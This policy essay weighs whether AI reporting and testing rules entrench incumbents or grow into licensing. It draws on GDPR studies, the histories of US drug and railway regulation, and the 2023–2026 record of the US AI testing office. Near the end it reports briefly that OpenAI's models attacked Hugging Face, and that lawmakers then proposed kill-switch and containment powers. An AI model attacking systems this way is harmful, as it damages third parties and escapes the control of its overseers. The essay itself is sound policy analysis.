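The accusation against Anthropic concerned reporting duties. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies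 with annual revenue below $500 million.

Amodei's reply is mostly right about the law. SB 53's main duty, publishing a safety framework, applies only to developers above that revenue. But a smaller company that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Those duties are light, and very few small companies train such models. The reply does not settle the question of Anthropic's motives, which was Sacks's real subject. But the no-regret label depends less on motives than on the law's effects, because a company's sincerity does not determine whether a law it supports harms its competitors.

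In September 2026 critics also objected to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill under which independent verification organisations would check AI developers. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X warns that the result could resemble a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. A shortage of approved assessors could then limit how many firms enter the market, even if no official turned any away.

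Nobody yet knows how long the queue for assessors would be, because the licensed market doesn't exist. The queue would delay the largest companies first, since the bill would require licensed assessors only for companies with over five billion dollars in revenue and at least ten billion in AI development spending over three years. Amuse on X accepts that "a garage lab" would not face this on its first day, but a company growing into the top tier could still be delayed. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office examine the assessor market every year, which the newsletter calls useful but late, since reporting a shortage would not add assessors. It would prefer published waiting times, written reasons for rejection, and a right to take valid evidence from one assessor to another.

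### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

The threat to small firms varies a good deal with the type of duty. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assessed four types separately in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* and found some risk to competition in each.

Guha and colleagues think disclosure may favour well-resourced incumbents because smaller developers find it harder to comply. It can also help competitors coordinate. They cite a study of petrol stations in which mandatory price disclosure weakened competition, particularly in poorer areas. American securities law already deals with part of the problem by requiring less of smaller companies. Guha and colleagues still recommend adverse event reporting, because the government currently has little ability to identify and verify emerging risks, and such reporting needs only limited technical and institutional capacity.

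Registration, in their account, is closer to a formality than to a request for permission. It helps most when it informs a particular government decision, and it gives incident reports a stable list of systems to refer to. Onerous registration would concentrate development in large organisations. It could also burden the open-source researchers who supply much of what the public knows about large models, and so reduce the information it was meant to produce.

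Guha and colleagues are most worried about licensing, which they call "particularly susceptible to capture". They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health-care occupations, and an estimate that bringing a new drug or biological treatment to market costs a median of $1.141 billion. Licensing did improve the quality of some previously unregulated health services, but Guha and colleagues expect the side effects of an AI licence, including concentrated economic power and less outside scrutiny of models, to be larger than those of disclosure or registration.

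Auditing could let the government verify companies' claims without hiring a large technical staff. But extensive audits would be a heavier burden for small companies and for services that change continuously. Some of the demand for audits comes from businesses that expect to benefit. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, created an audit tool and then worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for New York City's law requiring bias audits of such software. The constituency Volokh's theory predicts can therefore form before a law passes.

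A rule's label does not guarantee its effect. Guha and colleagues warn that a disclosure rule that is extraordinarily expensive to follow works like a licence or a ban, because few companies can meet it. They also advise against creating a single new AI superregulator, partly because at least eight agencies already have some authority over AI.

Advocates of licensing have conceded part of this objection. "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper that made a detailed case for licensing frontier AI, said that only the highest-risk activities would warrant it, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said licensing could be excessive for the systems of the time. It also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and acknowledged that regulation can increase incumbents' power even when the regulator has enough expertise.

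### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best numbers from a comparable field concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It regulates how organisations collect and use personal data and applies to small firms as well as large ones.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps entering fell by half in the following quarters. Many apps that leave a store have few users, so the exits alone may not have harmed consumers much. The paper treats the missing entrants as the greater concern, because nobody can reliably predict which new app will succeed. Using a model of the market's long-run state with and without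 the law, it estimates that the GDPR reduced both consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) and total app use by about a third.

Those last two figures depend on the model's assumptions, while the falls in entry and availability come more directly from the data. But the GDPR applied to any app that served Europeans, wherever its developer was based, so there was no large group of otherwise similar apps exempt from the law to use as a comparison.

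Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement before and after GDPR enforcement began. For visitors from the EU, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the leading suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of concentration rose by 17%. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

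These studies are good evidence that a privacy rule made in good faith can reduce entry and favour large suppliers, but much weaker evidence about a law like SB 53. The GDPR governs the use of personal data, which is central to many apps' business, and it applies even to developers with almost no revenue. Its heaviest fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a small firm's maximum fine can exceed its entire revenue. A requirement that a few very large companies publish safety frameworks could not have removed a third of the apps in a store.

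The concentration among suppliers might carry over to AI more easily, because it came from customers' choices. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model may prefer a developer whose safety framework is required by law and has been checked by an auditor. An exempt start-up would avoid compliance costs but couldn't offer buyers the same reassurance. The privacy studies suggest that AI buyers might behave this way, but they can't establish it.

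### Whether size thresholds spare entrants

Supporters usually answer the fixed-cost argument by proposing to exempt small firms. But a firm may lose its exemption if it grows or if the legislature changes the threshold.

AI companies can outgrow a revenue threshold quickly, but growth also makes the duty more affordable. Anthropic's annualised revenue was roughly $100 million at the start of 2024, about $1 billion a year later, and about $7 billion by October 2025. A law with SB 53's revenue threshold would have exempted the company at first and covered it soon after. However, a fixed cost of $2 million is 10% of revenue for the small firm in the table and only 0.4% for a firm that has just reached $500 million. The objection that firms can outgrow the threshold is therefore fairly weak, unless the duties cost far more than reporting does.

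A threshold based on computing power is riskier for entrants. A start-up can spend investors' money on a very large training run before it has many customers, so the duty may start to apply just as the company becomes a serious competitor and is least able to pay for compliance. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its main duty only to companies with both a large model and high revenue.

Any threshold also gives firms a reason to stay below it. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell under the limit. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French labour laws that begin to apply at 50 employees. Many firms stay just below that size. They estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, and found that small firms were the main winners, while workers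 lost most and large firms lost less. A size exemption can therefore be wasteful and still protect entrants.

Legislatures have both lowered and raised such thresholds. In 1972 Congress extended the ban on employment discrimination from firms with 25 or more employees to firms with 15 or more. In 2018 it raised the size at which banks automatically faced the stricter Dodd-Frank rules from 50 billion dollars in assets to 250 billion. The thresholds in American AI bills have so far mostly moved up. California's SB 1047 used a training-cost test, and the later SB 53 used a revenue test for its main duty. New York's RAISE Act also started with a test based on computing costs, which later amendments replaced with SB 53's revenue figure. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at ten times that figure.

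That record covers only about three years, and the pattern could reverse for a reason unrelated to capture. A size exemption makes sense if dangerous models are expensive to build. Guha and colleagues expect that regulators who rely on model size would have to lower the threshold repeatedly as smaller models improve. They also note that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a rule limited to companies with many users would have missed it. DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model raised the same difficulty for SB 1047. If a small laboratory releases something plainly dangerous, people worried about safety will push for a lower threshold, even if incumbents do not lobby for one.

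### Regulators that are too weak, and what companies lobby for

Capture can also produce a regulator that does too little. The 2023 licensing researchers warned that an agency without enough expertise would depend on what developers chose to tell it, making capture more likely and enforcement weaker. Here the risk of capture is a reason to build capacity, because an agency with its own testers can check a company's claims. Guha and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring-software vendor that publicised an audit whose scope it appears to have severely limited. A public body that accepted such audits would spend public money, reveal little, and give customers a reason to trust the company.

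People often disagree about how a regulator is failing. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect auditors' work. According to Guha and colleagues, some critics accuse the board of overreach and waste, while others think it defers too much to accounting firms, noting that 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022 were expected to be deficient. Research has still found that its inspections improved audit quality.

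Large AI companies have often lobbied against binding duties. TIME reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that OpenAI had pressed European officials to soften the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, whereas Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of the industry also opposed SB 53. This opposition suggests that reporting duties do not reliably benefit the largest firms.

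By September 2026 OpenAI's position had changed. Its lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report that Amuse on X describes, and Vice President Vance said he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. The bill would also override some state laws, which gives a large company a reason to support it even if it doesn't affect smaller competitors. A firm that wanted to raise those competitors' costs would normally want the duties to apply to them, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked for a framework aimed at "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Lobbying records of large developers asking for lower thresholds, or for tests that only their own methods could pass, would be stronger evidence of an attempt to exclude entrants.

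## Whether reporting and testing bodies outside AI became regulators

If the foothold objection is right, bodies that begin by collecting information or running tests will tend to gain the power to forbid things. The American regulators of drugs and railways fit this pattern well, but a pollution register and an advisory office that served Congress fit it badly.

### Drug law, from labels to proof

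Before 1906 the Bureau of Chemistry, part of the US Department of Agriculture, was close to what the AI debate calls an evaluation body. It analysed foods and published its findings, but had little power over what anyone sold. From 1902 its chief, Harvey Wiley, fed preservatives to volunteers to see whether they fell ill. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 put the bureau in charge of removing adulterated and mislabelled products from interstate trade, though companies could still sell new drugs without anyone's permission.

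In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2006) tested three explanations for the 1906 law and found some truth in each. Producers wanted to hurt their rivals. For example, makers of cream of tartar baking powder claimed that cheaper alum baking powder was dangerous. Federal officials wanted wider mandates. Women's groups and public health reformers wanted people to know what they were buying. These aims conflicted, and every general food and drug bill failed until 1906, when Upton Sinclair's meatpacking novel *The Jungle* and a series of magazine exposés brought the subject wide public attention. The producers did not get exactly what they had lobbied for, because they could not fully control the agency or the courts that applied the law.

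The agency, by then called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), played a much larger part in the push for the next law. In 1933 it recommended a complete revision of the 1906 act, according to EBSCO. It assembled an exhibit of dangerous or worthless products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018) adds that the FDA hired a former advertising copywriter, Ruth Lamb, as its first chief education officer. She turned the exhibit into a book, which helped win over the women's groups whose support proved critical. The foothold objection describes this kind of agency, which uses public money to build a constituency for its own expansion.

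Even so, the bill stalled in Congress for five years. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new sulfa drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the FDA assigned most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the case. They found that the company's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol. According to the FDA's own history, *Part II*, the public outcry carried the bill through Congress and reshaped its drug provisions. From 1938 a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had prepared the bill and could explain the deaths, but its five years of lobbying had not been enough to get the bill passed.

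The third step came in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and Australia, had caused thousands of birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the American market by refusing to accept the manufacturer's evidence of safety. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and by requiring the FDA to explicitly approve each drug. Under the 1938 law, an application had taken effect automatically if the agency did not object in time.

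Thalidomide was unsafe, and the existing safety review had largely kept it out of the United States. The disaster nevertheless helped to pass a requirement that drugs be proven effective, which would not have been needed to prevent it. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, credits Carpenter with documenting how officials exploited such opportunities to expand their influence. In Carpenter's account, officials had begun to weigh effectiveness in the 1950s, before any statute required it.

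Scholars often say that new regulatory laws follow tragedies, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which describes the claim as an alternative to capture theory. In drug law, tragedy mostly explains when Congress acted. The content of the laws depended more on the bills already before Congress, and the agency had a large part in writing the 1938 bill.

None of this shows that the growth was a mistake. Few people would now let a company sell an untested solvent as medicine. The 1962 rule is more contested. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half without making them noticeably better. His critics replied that the number was falling in other countries too. Whether any of the three steps was harmful may therefore depend on whether Peltzman was right.

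### A railway commission that came to license trucks

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887. Railways had to publish their rates, keep them "reasonable" and file annual reports. The commission could investigate complaints and order a railway to stop an unlawful practice, but had to go to court if the railway ignored the order. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission could not set future rates. The commission grew in stages, and different people wanted each stage.

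| Year | New power | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Stronger action against secret discounts | Railways, which were losing money to large customers who demanded them |
| 1906 | Setting maximum rates after a complaint | Shippers, President Theodore Roosevelt and the commission |
| 1920 | Setting minimum rates and approving new lines | Congress, as it returned railways to private control after the First World War |
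| 1935 | Licensing interstate trucking companies and overseeing their rates | Railways, state regulators, the commission and eventually many established truckers |

After its defeat in 1897, the commission repeatedly told Congress that it could not do its job without power over rates, and shippers and legislators could see from its case files what the weak law had failed to stop. This sequence is an example of Volokh's enforcement-need mechanism, and no single disaster explains it.

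The commission's existence also made it easier for Congress to extend regulation to trucking in 1935. Trucks were taking freight from the railways, and the commission already had examiners, procedures and a theory of fair rates. The result was the system of entry control that Stigler later criticised. The ICC is therefore the best historical case for both halves of the foothold objection, since it gained power and then used it to shield established firms.

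Congress removed most of the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over rail rates and trucking in 1980. It abolished the commission in 1995 and gave its remaining powers to a new Surface Transportation Board. An economist who thinks the trucking rules were a mistake would say they did damage for 45 years, from 1935 to 1980.

The ICC also started with more than a reporting duty. The 1887 law already forbade unreasonable rates, so the commission's early weakness was in enforcement. An AI agency that collects safety reports under a law with no substantive rules would need larger legal changes to become a regulator.

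### A pollution register that stayed a register

The Toxics Release Inventory is a purer example of a reporting duty. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial sites that handle more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a company can report an enormous quantity without breaking this law, though it may be breaking another.

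The reporting duty has grown since then. In the 1990s the EPA added chemicals to the list, extended the duty to industries such as mining and power generation, and lowered the reporting threshold for some persistent poisons. It relaxed some requirements in 2006, and Congress restored them in 2009. This looks like the small-steps mechanism, but after four decades the steps have led only to more reporting.

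Supporters of disclosure credit the inventory with reducing pollution. Reported releases of the chemicals it originally covered fell by nearly half in its first dozen years or so. The economist James Hamilton found that companies named in the first figures, which the EPA published in 1989, lost an average of about $4 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. If disclosure caused those cuts, it did so without forbidding anything, which is what supporters of AI reporting duties hope for.

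Researchers disagree about how much of the fall was real and how much of it disclosure caused. Companies estimate many releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same. A site that drops just below the threshold stops reporting and appears to have cut its releases to zero. Lori Bennear calculated that this effect could account for as much as 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the large falls that some plants reported with readings from air monitors, which did not always show a matching improvement. Other laws were also becoming stricter in these years. The share price evidence is less affected by these problems because it measures a single day's reaction, but it shows only that investors cared about the figures, not that the air became cleaner.

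The inventory also has a weakness as a test of the growth prediction, because the EPA could already require permits under other laws and had no need to turn this one into a permit system. The inventory's figures also contributed to restrictions under a different law. They showed companies releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and supporters of a tougher air pollution law used that number. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require emission standards for 189 hazardous pollutants. Someone who looks only at the inventory will miss this path from reporting to restriction. Casper and colleagues would call this a success because the evidence persuaded legislators, while a critic of the 1990 standards would count it against the inventory.

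### The advisory office that Congress closed

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until 1995. It wrote some 750 reports and never acquired power over a company. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that Congress stopped funding the office after Republicans won control. The law that established the office is still in force, so Congress could revive it with an appropriation, but it has not done so in three decades.

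The case of the Office of Technology Assessment refutes the idea that an expert body, once established, is safe from closure. It is weaker evidence about whether such a body would seek power, because the office worked for Congress, and an arm of Congress cannot enforce the law against private firms under the American separation of powers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which already administers export controls, so it does not face the same constitutional barrier. A closer comparison would be an executive body that has only ever investigated and made recommendations, such as the National Transportation Safety Board.

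### How often American agencies end

Four cases are too few to show how common growth is, and researchers who have studied agencies more systematically have mostly counted how often they die instead. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, checked which organisations inside federal executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and followed each from its first year. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, did much the same for the bodies the federal government set up in Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

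| Study | Agencies followed | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 alive in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | 15% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97 | 251 by the end of 1997 | 59% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–36 | 47 by 2007 | 75% |

(Lewis prints his share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. He also describes Kaufman's result as 27 out of 421, a total that includes agencies created after 1923.)

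The gap is even wider as a yearly rate. Lewis's data have 6,550 observations, one for each agency in each year, so 251 endings is a rate of about 3.8% a year. The rate for Kaufman's 1923 group is roughly 0.3%.

Much of the disagreement comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. An agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither of his two snapshots. The agencies in his 1923 group had also already survived their early years. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), which Lewis wrote with Carpenter, found that the risk of termination is highest about five years after an agency starts work. Kaufman looked only inside the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones, and many of his organisations carried out basic functions of the state. He admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity", and the first heading in his book is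 "Maybe yes, maybe no". A reviewer in the libertarian magazine Reason still reported that he had answered yes to his own question.

Lewis's definition of termination pushes his figure the other way. He counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions change, even if some of its staff and work continue elsewhere. The ICC therefore counts as terminated, although the Surface Transportation Board inherited its remaining duties. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an authority it has established in law. This matters more to the foothold objection than the headline percentage, because a developer who needs a permit faces much the same burden whichever office issues it.

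Cushman's list of independent commissions in *The Problem of the Independent Regulatory Commissions* illustrates the difficulty. It has ten entries, from the ICC in 1887 to the Maritime Commission in 1936, and only four still exist under the same name. But one of the other six, the Federal Radio Commission, was replaced by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephones as well as radio. Under Lewis's method, that counts as a death, though a critic of regulation would call it growth.

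Later research mostly supports Lewis's view that agencies are mortal. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, compared eleven studies from several countries and found that on average 54% of the organisations ended during the period studied. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies covering companies, charities and governments. Glor expected companies to die fastest but found the highest average death rate in the American federal government.

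The New Deal figures fit poorly with Higgs's ratchet. More than half of those agencies, created in an economic emergency, lasted no longer than 12 years, and Democrats, who had created them, closed 83% of the ones that ended. However, the survivors include the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Social Security Administration. A count that weights every agency equally can show a 75% closure rate even when most of the power and money remains.

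Survival also depends on the kind of agency. Kuipers and colleagues report that advisory bodies are more likely to end than other agencies, and regulatory bodies are less likely to. Lewis found that an agency created by statute is about half as likely to be terminated as one created by executive action, and that the risk rises by about 67% under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. An AI testing centre with no regulatory powers and no statute would therefore be less likely than average to survive. CAISI would probably last longer if Congress wrote it into law, as Winter and Bullock want, which would be beneficial if the centre is useful and harmful if the foothold objection is right.

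### Why famous regulators mislead

Even an exact measure of how often agencies close wouldn't show how often small bodies become regulators. An agency can do the same modest job for a century, or gain sweeping powers and close ten years later. Studies of survival record when agencies ended, and histories of growth tend to begin with agencies that grew. Trimm, for example, examined a selected group of large independent regulators to learn how they had developed and expanded. This is a sensible way to learn how growth happens, but it can't show how often, because the sample leaves out bodies that stayed small.

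Lewis suspects that people believe agencies are immortal because they remember the ones that still exist. Few have heard of the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board. Bodies that only test or report, the kind that matters here, are even easier to overlook. Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies and research institutions from his list, so it probably contains few of them.

Studying only the bodies that ended up as regulators can exaggerate the risk that an information-gathering body will become one. Suppose a government sets up 200 bodies to gather information, and 10 of them become regulators. It also creates 20 regulators that have full powers from the start. A historian who studies all 30 regulators will find that a third of them began as information gatherers, even though only 5% of the information gatherers became regulators.

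The added escalation risk would be lower still. If 3% of comparable industries acquired a regulator without first having an information body, having one added two percentage points. If half of that extra regulation was unjustified, the added risk was one point, which is the threshold at which a measure stops being no-regret in the earlier worked example.

A fair count would have to start from a list of every body that a government created in a given period to collect reports, run tests or give advice, whatever became of it later. For each one, the researcher would record its initial powers and every later change, such as a new right to demand information, set a binding standard or block a product. The researcher would also note who asked for each change and whether a disaster came first, and would have to track powers that moved to a successor and information that another agency used, as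 happened with the Toxics Release Inventory. These bodies would then need to be compared with similar industries that had no such body, to estimate how often restrictions arrive anyway. Deciding which restrictions were unjustified would still require judgment, and people who disagree about the 1962 drug law would classify it differently.

Nobody appears to have made such a count. Kuipers and colleagues propose that researchers record every structural change to an agency, including new names, mergers and changes in legal autonomy, instead of classifying agencies as surviving or terminated. That would help, but structural changes don't necessarily show changes in what an agency can forbid. The drug and railway histories show that a weak body can become a strong regulator, but how often this happens will remain unknown until someone collects data on changes in agencies' powers.

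## What became of government AI testing bodies from 2023 to 2026

Governments set up their first AI testing bodies in 2023. Three years is too short to show how often such bodies become regulators, but these cases avoid a problem with the histories of the FDA and the ICC, which were chosen because those bodies had already grown powerful. The record is also recent enough to show whether the testers asked for each new power or politicians did, in reaction to something else.

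### One American office under three names

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute could not delay a model's release, even if its tests found problems.

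By Lewis's findings, this agency was easy to close, because it had no statute behind it and in January 2025 a president from the other party revoked the order that had created it. Yet it survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". It would continue to test models, draft voluntary standards and sign agreements with developers.

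According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden back doors in foreign systems, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. A duty to oppose regulation, even if only foreign regulation, is nearly the opposite of what the foothold objection predicts. It better fits the worry about capture, as does CAISI's role as industry's main point of contact in the government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites that role and the voluntary agreements as reasons to doubt that CAISI's tests are independent of industry.

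CAISI took on more work without gaining new powers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could measure what the models themselves could do. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, with staff from other agencies taking part.

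Funding hardly changed. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* shows the same ceiling for fiscal 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years.

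CAISI got its third name because Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A month later, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division with a budget of $10 million a year that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and now answered informally to the White House.

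### From voluntary tests to a bill for compulsory ones

The sequence that most resembles a foothold began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking skills. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering whether the government should vet new models. Hatheway relays one option, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence would review the models. That option left out CAISI, the office that already did such reviews, and industry sources told the newspaper that the government had sidelined it.

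In May, Zvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should supervise frontier releases. Critics of bureaucracy would expect such a fight, but it was between a whole department and agencies much older than CAISI, and they would probably have had the same ambitions if CAISI had never existed.

The order became milder before Trump signed it. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The 2 June version allows up to 30 days. BGR found one other notable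 change, a requirement that the lead agencies consult the commerce secretary.

The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves CAISI a very small role. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, and the order does not name CAISI.

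The clause that disclaims licensing covers only one section of the order. Congress could still require licences, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including the export controls that soon shut off Anthropic's newest models for nineteen days.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. On 4 August Axios reported that the White House would not release it, and on 10 September it was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the framework "risks becoming as prescriptive as a licensing regime". The public would not learn which companies it covered, what criteria the testers used, or who the trusted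 partners were. Most of his article, though, argues that secret tests cannot reassure anyone and leave room for cronyism.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) explains how a voluntary scheme could bind companies. She writes that in the eight weeks after the order, the process seemed to have no published criteria and no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that the companies probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She thinks review before release is reasonable in principle, but fears that White House discretion will become the permanent way of governing frontier AI. She proposes publishing the thresholds and classifying only the methods. Export rules worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength and secret methods of assessment.

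Because the document is secret, outsiders can't check either warning against it. The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer declining the review and releasing its model without reprisal.

On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and others. The NSA would examine whether a covered model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, both before its first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

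That is licensing in most respects, but the default favours the developer. The 1938 drug law had a similar default until Congress removed it in 1962, so a critic who expects the AI bill to become stricter later has a precedent.

Gottheimer publicly justified the bill by pointing to recent events. He announced it on 18 September, two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and six days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying that warning signs were "flashing red". In November he said that voluntary testing could not replace national security oversight, and that private testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job.

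Still, the bill borrows heavily from the voluntary scheme. It keeps the same reviewing agency and the same initial 30-day period, and the NSA could reuse the classified tests the order required it to develop. This is how Volokh's lower-cost mechanism works. But any foothold the order created was for the NSA, and CAISI gained nothing obvious from it.

| Step | What prompted it | The testing body's part |
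|---|---|---|
| Agreements with two developers, August 2024 | Biden's 2023 order | Negotiated and signed them |
| Agreements with three more, May 2026 | Commerce Department and White House policy, soon after the Mythos alarm | Negotiated and signed them |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Mythos | None named; the order has other agencies consult its parent, NIST |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | A deadline in the order | Some role, though its extent is secret |
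| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | AI incidents and warnings from the industry | None in the sponsor's public case |

The last column covers only what is public. Civil servants rarely campaign openly for more power, and CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration during the dispute over Anthropic's models. Transformer's reporting suggests the meetings had little influence on the outcome.

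Other members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack without waiting for any testing body. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that House members proposed in July letting the government shut down or restrict risky models. That power would be more drastic than any in the June order. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

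### Putting CAISI into statute

Congress never formally authorised CAISI, so an administration could close it without a vote. The AI Security and Innovation Act would formally authorise the office, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had appropriated for 2026. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

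The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called his own figure "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer reports that the figure was also low because a procedural rule kept the committee from going above $20 million. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Transformer that this money would let CAISI do roughly what it already does, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

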